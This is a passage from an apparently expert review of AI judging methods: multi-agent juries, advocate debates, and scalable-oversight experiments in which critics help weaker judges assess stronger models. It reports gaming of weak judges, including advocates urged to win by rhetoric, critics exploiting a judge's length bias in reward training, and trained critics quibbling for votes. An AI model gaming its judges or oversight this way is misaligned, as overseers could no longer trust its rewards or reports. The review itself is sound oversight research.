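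When both referees had the same role description, ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 53.8%, the same as when it judged alone. Chan and colleagues conclude that different personas are essential, which is a strong claim to base on five questions. Accuracy peaked at 62.5% with three or four roles and then declined, and extra turns of discussion brought no clear gain.

### Advocates for each answer

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) assigns advocates to defend each answer before a judge, with optional jurors. It offers two protocols, which also appear in an earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models through Iterative Debates* (Bandi and Harrasse, 2024).

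In Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation (MORE), each of the two answers has three advocates, who each write a defence of it. The judge scores the two groups from 1 to 20 on each of six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and how well they deal with the opponent's points. The answer with the higher total wins.

In Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE), each answer has one advocate, and the debate lasts up to four rounds. After each round, the judge scores both sides and gives feedback that the advocates use in the next round. An optional jury of five, with personas such as a retired ethics professor and a young environmental activist, reads the debate and votes.

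Suppose one advocate has to defend the answer that there are six primes from 1 to 16, and the other has to defend the wrong answer, seven. The first can point out that 15 is 3 times 5. But the judge scores the defences, so a skilful advocate could win with a bad answer. One of the advocate prompts even recommends "rhetoric and persuasion to win over the audience".

SAMRE stops early if the judge favours the same answer twice running. If dᵣ is the first answer's score minus the second's in round r, the debate ends when

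dᵣ × dᵣ₋₁ > 0.

The judge's verdict then depends on the average scores over all the rounds. If the same answer leads in rounds 1 and 2, the debate stops there, and the second round only confirms the verdict the judge would have given after round 1. In a longer debate, averaging can oddly favor the answer that lost the last two rounds. For example, if the first answer leads by 10 in round 1 but trails by 2 and 3 in the next two rounds, the debate stops because the second answer has led twice, but the first answer wins on average.

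A single judge needs one call to the model. MORE needs at least seven, six for the defences and one for the judgment. SAMRE needs three per round, so stopping after two rounds instead of four takes six calls instead of twelve. A jury of five adds five more. Calls differ in length, so these counts are a rough guide to cost. Harrasse and colleagues add an explicit token budget and report a favourable trade-off between cost and accuracy.

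The 2024 version compared the protocols with a single judge on MT-Bench, counting how often each chose the answer that human experts preferred.

| Model | One judge | MORE | SAMRE with jurors | SAMRE without jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 82% | 84% | 85% |
| Qwen | 82% | 84% | 86% | 88% |
| Gemini | 83% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 87% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 85% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
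| GPT-3.5-turbo | 81% | 83% | 85% | 86% |

Both protocols beat the single judge with every model, and SAMRE without jurors does so by five to seven points. Adding the jury requires extra computation and slightly lowers accuracy with every model. The gain from SAMRE without jurors is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold for every model except GPT-3.5-turbo (p = 0.055). The reported p-values are consistent with tests on about 80 observations, perhaps one for each MT-Bench question.

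The single judge also had a poor prompt. It had to score how well each answer addressed the opponent's points, although there was no opponent, and it gave its scores before explaining them. The prompt also included the advice "Don't overthink!" A more careful judging procedure helped some of Soumik's single judges on MT-Bench, so SAMRE's advantage might shrink or disappear against a better baseline.

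Harrasse and colleagues extend the tests to two more benchmarks, AlignBench and AUTO-J. They report state-of-the-art agreement with human judgments, measured by accuracy and kappa. They also report less position and length bias, which they credit to anonymity and varied roles. Anonymity can stop a judge from favouring a name, but the judge can still see which answer is longer.

The 2024 scores can't be compared with ChatEval's 60% to 64%. ChatEval's human verdicts include ties, while the 2024 data record only wins and losses, so a judge is more likely to match the 2024 verdicts by chance. The questions and most of the models also differ.

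### What the convergence model assumes

Harrasse and colleagues also argue mathematically that debate makes verdicts more reliable. Under their assumptions, the gap between the two answers' scores settles around the true difference with more rounds, and the chance of ranking the answers wrongly approaches zero.

The 2024 version used a simpler model. It puts the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 and ignores which answer is ahead. After i rounds, of which w widened the gap, the gap δ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on that scale:

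δᵢ ~ Beta(α + w, β + i − w), with mean (α + w) / (α + β + i).

Here α and β describe the starting expectation. If both are 1 and all four rounds widen the gap, its expected size is 5/6, or about 0.83. If only two of the four do, it is 0.5. Bandi and Harrasse then prove that

P(δᵢ ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − 4 Var(δᵢ) / ε²,

so that with enough rounds the gap almost certainly comes within any chosen distance ε of its maximum.

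The proof assumes that, in the long run, nearly every round widens the gap. Two equally good answers would then end up as far apart as a good and a bad one, and the wrong answer could be ahead. The 2026 result is more useful because it concerns the true difference between the answers, including which is better.

Updating a Beta distribution by counting successes normally assumes that each round is an independent trial with the same chance of success. SAMRE's rounds aren't independent, because the advocates build on earlier arguments and the judge sees its previous scores. One of the judge's prompts also includes the instruction "Aim for your feedback to lead to more divergent scores in future rounds," so the gap may widen because the judge is following instructions.

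Even if the judge's errors were independent, they would also need to average out to zero. Suppose the answer of six should lead by 0.10, but the judge's length bias gives the longer answer of seven an extra 0.15. The average score then settles on a 0.05 lead for seven, and each further round makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

The argument for using several advocates has a similar weakness. Bandi and Harrasse claim that taking the best of several defences on each side widens the gap between their scores, but their proof assumes that the stronger side gains more. The weaker side may have more room to improve. If the best of three defences raises the stronger side from 0.90 to 0.92 and the weaker from 0.60 to 0.75, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.17.

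### An advocate and a skeptic for one essay trait

Advocates can also argue over a single piece of writing, which is closer to rating one speech. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores school essays this way, one trait at a time. The Advocate must mention only strengths, the Skeptic reads its argument and replies with only weaknesses, and neither gives a score. If the trait is organisation and the essay is a story about patience, the Advocate might argue that the story moves clearly from a long wait to its reward, and the Skeptic might reply that the ending is abrupt.

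The judge reads both arguments, along with similar essays that people have already scored, ideally one for each possible score. It also receives each arguer's confidence, measured as the probability the model gave to the first token of its message. It then gives the essay a whole-number score.

On one set of essays, MADRAG with GPT-5 agreed with human scores for ideas at a weighted kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.69 between human raters. For conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, its kappa was 0.19, compared with 0.57 between human raters. Debating strengths and weaknesses probably works better for judging ideas than for counting mistakes. Keramati and colleagues attribute the improvement on higher-level traits to debate and the better calibration to the retrieved essays, so the division of roles explains only part of the result.

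The paper also claims that MADRAG with GPT-4 models consistently beats CSR-J, an earlier prompting-only method, but its own table contradicts this. On the same essays, MADRAG with GPT-4o scored 0.40 for ideas, 0.38 for organisation and 0.35 for style, while CSR-J with GPT-4 scored 0.55, 0.58 and 0.47.

If token confidence showed which arguments were sound, the judge could give those more weight. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using two sets of essays. GPT-4o-mini played both roles, and GPT-5-mini rated each argument on instruction-following, justification and use of evidence. An argument with a serious failure, such as invented evidence, scored zero overall.

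The researchers calculated many statistics from the token probabilities, and the table shows the best one for each purpose. AUROC is the chance that a statistic ranks a randomly chosen failed argument as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Role | Essay set | Rank correlation with overall quality | AUROC for serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 7 | 0.379 | 0.849 |
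| Advocate | 8 | 0.320 | 0.759 |
| Skeptic | 7 | 0.208 | 0.638 |
| Skeptic | 8 | 0.196 | 0.630 |

Confidence predicts serious failures by the Advocate fairly well, but it only weakly predicts quality in either role. These figures probably overstate how well it predicts, because choosing the best of many statistics on the same data favours those that did well by chance. The most useful statistic was usually the range of the first three tokens' log-probabilities, which MADRAG's judge doesn't receive.

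The researchers attribute the difference between the roles to their typical mistakes. The Advocate's exaggeration ranges from slight to severe, and the quality of its arguments varies accordingly. The Skeptic's most common mistake is to criticise the placeholders that hide names and numbers in the essays, despite instructions to ignore them. It either does this or doesn't, which leaves little variation in quality for confidence to reflect. The quality scores are a rough measure, because no people rated the arguments and GPT-5-mini gave 93.1% of them full marks for evidence.

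### Five jurors and the same mistake

Voting helps only if the jurors make different mistakes. Take five jurors who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.7³ × 0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make all the same errors, their majority verdict is also right 70% of the time, so the developer pays for five verdicts that are no more accurate than one.

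Real panels fall in between, and Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a formula that covers these cases. Let p be one juror's accuracy and ρ the correlation between jurors' errors. Each question has its own chance q that a juror gets it right, which varies between questions as

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1.

When ρ is close to 0, every question has nearly the same q, and the votes are almost independent. When ρ is close to 1, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the votes on a question are usually all right or all wrong.

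A second formula gives the number of independent jurors that a panel of k is worth, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). For five jurors with 70% accuracy, the two formulas give the following:

| Correlation ρ | Majority right | Worth in independent jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 76.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 72.9% | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 70.6% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 |

Yang and colleagues measured ρ for juries made by sampling one model several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. A single judgment by Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a jury of three and 48.2% for a jury of five. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar, while those from the formula with ρ were typically off by 0.8.

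Mixing models lowers the correlation between their errors but doesn't remove it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

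The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best judge was 71.8% accurate. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a standard method to estimate each judge's error rate, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure, with ten open-weight judges worth 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles and training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. If ten such judges each vote on 100 pairs of answers, their 1,000 votes are worth about 351 independent ones, and the margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as it would be for 1,000 independent votes.

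### Verdicts that change during a debate

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate the LLMBar comparisons for up to three rounds of rebuttal. The changes were much larger than any from voting. When Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. With Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1, it rose by 24.3 points, to 89.7%. Pairs from the same family, and pairs of two strong judges, gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

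GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate brought the pair roughly to the level of its stronger member. Qwen3-4B may have recognised better arguments or just deferred to a more capable opponent. A developer with access to GLM-5.1 could have used it without the debate.

The program's handling of unreadable replies could also explain the result. It counted an unreadable reply in the first round as a vote for answer A, and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. Suppose 40 of a weak judge's first 100 replies are unreadable, and A is the right choice in half of those cases. If the judge later gives readable replies in those 40 cases and is right in 80% of them, accuracy rises by 12 points even if no argument has persuaded it. Yang and colleagues kept the verdicts from each round but not the original replies or a record of which were readable, so they can't tell how often this happened.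 They therefore treat the result as suggestive, and recommend that studies of judging by debate save the verdicts, the original replies, and a record of which replies were readable.

The same caution applies to SAMRE, because its single judge and debate judge differ in prompt and number of readings as well as in whether the judge reads advocates' arguments. Testing the debate judge's scoring prompt and repeated readings without the advocates would show how much their arguments contribute.

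### When a panel is worth its cost

Money is often better spent on a better judge than on repeated readings by a weaker one. On LLMBar, replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. If cost is proportional to model size, one reading by the larger model costs about half as much as five by the smaller model, and the accuracy gain is eight times as large.

A mixed panel makes more sense when a developer has several judges of similar quality and can't tell which is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the first set of sentence pairs, so the panel's 72.0% was a clear improvement on picking one at random. A few hundred items labelled by people might identify the best judge, and would also show how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Five equally good jurors may be worth paying for when mistakes have serious consequences and the correlation is around 0.2,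 but almost never when it is 0.7. Advocates need a separate justification, because they give the judge new arguments to consider instead of more votes. The 2024 results are promising, but the baseline was too weak to settle whether those arguments help.

These calculations all depend on knowing when a judge is wrong, but contested motions have no agreed correct verdict. If the models on a panel agree with each other more than with experienced human judges, they may share a bias toward polished prose, which adding more jurors of the same kind would only reinforce.

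Chat answers also differ from debates in that two answers to the same question don't respond to each other, so an advocate who points out a flaw may raise an objection the judge would otherwise miss. In a debate, the opponents have already had the chance to raise objections, and D3's advocates would be arguing about who won. Whether this would help the judge is unknown. MADRAG's results provide no evidence on this, since the essays it scored were pupils' stories about patience and laughter, with no opponent to answer.

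Personas could also do more harm on motions. A juror playing an environmental activist has no obvious stake in which chatbot gave better advice on stress, but may favour a car ban whichever side argues better. WUDC's manual asks judges to set such views aside. Adding a business owner to balance the activist might cancel out the panel's average bias, but it would not make either juror better at following the arguments.

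## A proposer and a critic before a weaker judge

Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether a critic makes a judge's verdicts more accurate. In this section's experiments, the judge is usually weaker than the debaters. Early results were mixed and depended largely on whether the debaters had information that the judge couldn't see.

### Debates with and without a hidden text

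*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story.

They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one model and may ask it questions. They ran every consultancy question twice, once with the model assigned to defend the right answer and once the wrong one. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

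| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This kind of consultancy is a weak baseline, though, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the consultant gets 50% of answers right, however capable the consultant is.

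*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, most of them without a hidden text. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only tasks of this kind, only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, gained significantly. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the debater. A judge may therefore not benefit from debate if it is too weak to use the arguments or strong enough to answer without them.

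Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. On the text-only tasks without a hidden text, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 84% but approve all its mistakes. Their judges came close to this, and found the consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges then caught far more of the first debater's errors, but accepted slightly fewer of its right answers. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their answers, even if they chose the same one.

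Elasky and Nakasako tried this in a study they described in February 2026, with mostly negative results. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, and showing the judge the answers without any speeches generally worked at least as well as either. In one coding test with two proposers, the judge approved 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the solutions. They first concluded that judges watching two confident debaters assume one of them is right. They later attributed the result to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the benchmark. That may not fully explain it, because the February study already used a partly repaired version of the benchmark.

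### A critic that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simpler format with one answer and one critic:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model in a different role, reads the solution, decides whether to agree or disagree, and gives its reasons.
3. The two exchange two rounds of speeches. They write each round at the same time, and neither may change its position.
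4. A weaker judge reads the task, the solution and the whole exchange, then labels the solution correct or incorrect.

The experiment involves no training. The researchers instruct the critic to agree with a sound solution and warn it that it loses if it objects to a correct one, so its goal is to be right rather than to oppose the proposer. One reader of their post called this a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that the format isn't adversarial.

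The two main baselines are open consultancy and ordinary RLAIF. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution and nobody replies. In the RLAIF baseline, the judge sees only the task and the answer. A variant of this baseline also shows the judge the critic's opening speech, but not the later speeches.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, which come with hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact new grid. The debaters could solve 61% to 74% of the tasks on their own, and the judges 13% to 65%.

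### Scoring the judge with macro-F1

Because most of the proposers' solutions are correct, a judge can get a respectable accuracy by approving all of them. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so that correct and incorrect solutions count equally. For each label,

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m),

where h is the number of times the judge used the label rightly, f the number of times it used it wrongly, and m the number of times it should have used the label but didn't.

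Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves everything. For the label "correct", h is 70, f is 30 and m is 0, so F1 is 140/170, or 0.82. For "incorrect", h is 0, so F1 is 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.70, but its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that approves 63 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 0.83 and a macro-F1 of 0.79.

The same reader pointed out that macro-F1 also has a weakness. A judge who tosses a coin scores about 0.48 in this example, more than the judge who approves everything, although neither knows anything about the solutions. Debate could therefore seem to help just by making judges approve less often. In reply, the researchers calculated that random judges with the approval rates seen in one of their comparisons would differ by about one point, while the real judges differed by 14. Plain accuracy also rose by 8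 to 11 points in the three pairings where debate helped, so the improvement is real, though it looks larger in macro-F1.

### Results for five pairings

Each pairing consists of a stronger model in both debating roles and a weaker judge from the same family. The gains below come from the paper, and the scores from a post on the same experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*

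| Debaters | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
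| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. Given the size of the experiment, a gain of more than three to five points is unlikely for the other two, but a smaller one is possible.

The first gain depends heavily on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own code and to work through an example itself. Elasky and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes invented bugs. In one case, the proposer and critic both correctly endorsed a program, but the judge rejected it for a supposed error that the line above prevents. With a simpler prompt, consultancy's score rose to 0.774 and debate's to 0.847, which cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Roughly half the original gain therefore came from a prompt that held back the baseline. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat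 the ARC tests with a simpler prompt, so the gains there may include a similar effect. A simpler prompt doesn't always help. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because more of its verdicts became unreadable.

The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain on code. Adding a second, independent consultant made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points. Elasky and colleagues didn't run this check on ARC, or compare debate with letting the judge read the bare answer several times.

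### Fewer wrong answers approved

The improvement came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. False approvals fell from 16.0% of all verdicts under consultancy to 8.7% under debate with the larger Qwen models, from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus. False rejections were already rare under consultancy and did not increase.

The paper calls this a fall in the false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of wrong solutions that the judge approves. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's solutions were wrong, so its judge went from approving about 61% of those wrong solutions to 33%. For Opus 4.5, the share fell from about 70% to 47%. The improvement is larger than it looks from the paper's figures, but a judge that approves nearly half of all wrong solutions would still be a poor source of reward in training.

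Consultancy had a different effect on the ARC judges' mistakes. When Opus 4.5 saw the proposer's explanation as well as the answer, its false rejections fell from 21.0% of verdicts to 2.5%, but its false approvals rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. Explaining the rule makes a correct grid easier to recognise, but it can also make a wrong one look right. The critic gives the judge a reason to test the explanation.

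In one programming problem, the task is to build a tree of n nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to s. The proposer's program reports that no such tree exists if s is less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three nodes, the smallest total is 5, from a root with two children (subtree sizes 3, 1 and 1). Without a critic, the judge reran the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge checked it, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and saw that the program would accept this impossible case.

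The critic had turned a question about a whole program into a small calculation that the judge could do. But a correct objection doesn't help if the judge fails to check it. In one problem given to the gpt-oss models, the critic pointed out that the proposer's program gives the wrong output when n is 0. The judge wrote in a table that the program handles this case separately, which it doesn't, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

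### What rebuttals add

Once the judge had read the critic's opening, the later speeches made almost no difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score went from 0.846 to 0.833, from 0.896 to 0.906, and from 0.761 to 0.773 when it read the full debate instead of the opening alone. Its verdict stayed the same on 94% to 99% of tasks. The rebuttals led the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, to change 104 rejections to approvals and 28 approvals to rejections, but its accuracy hardly changed.

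Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. The debate about primes proposed by Irving and colleagues needs several turns to narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. On a programming problem, though, a good critic can use its first message to name an input that breaks the program, so there is little left to narrow down. Rebuttals might help more on longer tasks, where the disputed step is harder to isolate.

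Leaving out the rebuttals also saves money. For the larger Qwen models, a full debate used about 60,000 tokens and cost 5.9 cents per problem, while the opening alone used 31,000 tokens and cost 2.1 cents. These figures exclude the proposer's solution. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend a single critique when the aim is to label an answer. They don't extend this recommendation to training, where debaters might learn to use the later rounds better.

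### When a critic should help

A critic does not always help when models are better at checking solutions than at producing them. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking, yet two of the judges gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues propose a stricter condition. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check instead of repeating them.

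The critic's score in the next table is the macro-F1 of its decisions to agree or disagree, calculated from the paper's error counts.

| Debaters | Critic | Judge with bare answer | Judge with critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

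In the first three pairings, the critic scored well above the judge, and the judge rose to about the critic's level after reading the critic's opening. In the last two, the critic did not outscore the judge. The paper describes the critic and judge in both as too close to tell apart, but by its counts the gpt-oss critic scored about six points below the judge.

Further runs with the larger Qwen debaters give better evidence, because Elasky and colleagues kept the debates the same and changed only the judge's size and prompt. The critic's lead is its score minus the judge's score when the judge sees only the answer.

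| Judge | Prompt | Critic's lead (points) | Debate's gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 19 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 11 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 7 | 1.9 |

The judge's gain shrinks as the critic's lead over it shrinks, and the last gain is too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern is partly arithmetic. If reading the critic always brings the judge to about the critic's level, the judge's gain must be about the size of the critic's lead.

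The second part of the condition is harder to support. To see whether judges checked claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own. In the pairings where debate helped, judges had done some in at least 91% of these verdicts when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the share was 67% with the bare answer and 82% with consultancy, but only 16% with the critic's opening and 31% with a full debate. The share fell less for Qwen3-4B. No person has checked these ratings, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one for gpt-oss-20B.

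Both judges that stopped checking also had critics with no useful lead, so the two parts of the condition failed together. We can't tell from these five pairings whether debate would have helped those judges if their critics had been better. It quite possibly would have, because a judge can gain from a better critic without checking anything. If Qwen3.5-35B had copied its critic's verdict every time, its score would have risen from 0.66 to 0.86, slightly above its score from reading the debate.

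The researchers concede in the post that their judges are "likely just rubber stamping". That is probably too strong, and it fits poorly with the high rates of checking in the paper. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. A judge that only copied the critic would score 1 and 0. The drop isn't an exact measure of deference, because the critic is more likely to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway.

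Checking matters most when the critic is wrong. Critics objected to correct solutions in about 1% to 2% of ARC puzzles and 3% to 11% of programming problems. One critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, called it an illegal colour, and maintained the objection after the proposer quoted the row. False objections could become more common if training rewards a critic for convincing the judge. Preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used such a reward, and critics without a word limit exploited the judge's length bias.

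Telling a judge to check for itself may not be enough, since the prompt that held back Qwen3.5-35B included that instruction. Kenton and colleagues also found that asking judges to reason before answering either made no difference to their accuracy or lowered it, perhaps because weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

### Other explanations for the split

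General capability could also explain which pairings benefited, because debate helped the more capable ones, and stronger models are likely to be better at both criticising and checking. The tasks also make the pairings harder to compare, since Gemini and Opus were tested only on ARC and the open models only on code. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) partly supports the idea that weak judges struggle with conflicting arguments. Its weakest judge did 6.3% better when two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while its two stronger judges did about 3% to 4% better with debate.

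Elasky and colleagues later added three sets of mathematics problems, pooled in the table below.

| Debaters | Bare answer | Critic's opening | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

They count gpt-oss as a success here because debate beat consultancy by more than six points. But the judge did just as well when it saw only the proposer's answer, with no defence or critique. The proposer's one-sided defence had made the judge's performance worse, and the critic only reversed that effect. On this evidence, the answer alone is a more useful baseline than consultancy, because a developer can always leave out the defence. Compared with that baseline, the critic helped in four of the eight combinations of models and task.

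Mathematics also shows a limit of grading by final answers. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found proposers that reached the right number through unsound reasoning. In one debate, the critic accepted an unproved claim on which the whole solution depended, but its approval still counted as correct because the final answer matched the answer key.

### Auditing a critic and a judge

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and judge on a small set of labelled examples before relying on them. A developer would collect reliably labelled solutions of the kind the system will assess. The judge would assess the answers without the critic's input, and the critic would separately agree or disagree with them. If the critic isn't clearly more accurate than the judge, there is little reason to use it. If it is, the developer would show the judge the critic's openings, measure the improvement,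 and read some verdicts to see whether the judge checked the objections.

A few dozen examples are too few to measure debate's gain reliably, and detecting a gain of five points would take many hundreds. The 95% intervals for the gain were 17 to 20 points wide with 120 puzzles, and about five to seven points wide with 976 programming problems.

Reading a judge's verdicts is also a weak test of whether it checks the critic's objections, because a judge can write out a convincing check that it never performed, as gpt-oss-20B did. A more direct test would give the judge correct solutions with confident but false objections, and wrong solutions with sound ones. A judge that checks should reject the false objections and accept the sound ones, while one that copies the critic would accept both. Using critics from a different model family would also help, since a critic and judge from the same family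 may miss the same errors.

The developer should also compare the judge's verdicts with the critic's own. If they are equally accurate, the judge adds no accuracy on these examples, and the reason to keep it is that the critic may be less trustworthy on others. The planted objections are then the most informative part of the audit, because they show how the judge would respond if the critic began to mislead it.

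This kind of audit needs labels, so for a motion such as the car ban it could cover only the factual claims. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can break questions without a clear answer into smaller claims that a judge can assess, but they haven't tested this.

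## Training a proposer and a critic against a frozen judge

Elasky and colleagues used untrained critics, so their results don't show whether a critic can stop a proposer from learning to exploit the judge during training. A team at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026).

Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters through self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself and learns from the results, using a version of DPO for multi-turn debates. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only format they tried in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters got stronger. But their debaters argued for assigned answers, often wrong ones, about a story that the judge couldn't read. Such an experiment can show that better debaters help a judge, but not whether learning to win debates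 improves the answers a model chooses for itself, which the DeepMind team measured.

### One model in both roles

The problems resemble those of AIME, a school mathematics competition, and each has a known final answer. The proposer writes a solution, the critic writes a critique of it, and the judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. Each debater can reason before writing, but neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

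A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both the proposer and the critic under different prompts, so training either role updates the same weights. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights never change. On its own, Flash Lite solves 66.7% of the validation problems, which are kept out of training. The proposer starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of training the judge is assessing a model that is better at math than it is.

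The judge votes eight times on each exchange. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

For comparison, the team trained the same model as a lone proposer in two ways. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge votes on the solution without a critique. With verified rewards, a program compares the final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, which shows roughly how well the proposer could do with a perfect judge.

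The main debate runs and the RLAIF runs use the answer key only to measure how accurate the proposer and the judge are. A developer who had a key would train on it, so these runs stand in for tasks that have no key, such as open-ended research or summarising a long document.

### Instructions and incentives

The team tried two prompts for the critic. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, the critic must find the error that changes the answer if the solution is wrong, and confirm the solution if it is right. Under the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, it must give the strongest evidence against the solution. If it can't find a mistake, it must point the judge to the part that most needs checking instead of conceding.

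Training produced the same behaviour under both prompts. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even as an Honest Broker. Its reward is zero if all eight votes go to the proposer, but 0.25 if a poor objection wins two votes. The trained critic had two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and it quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

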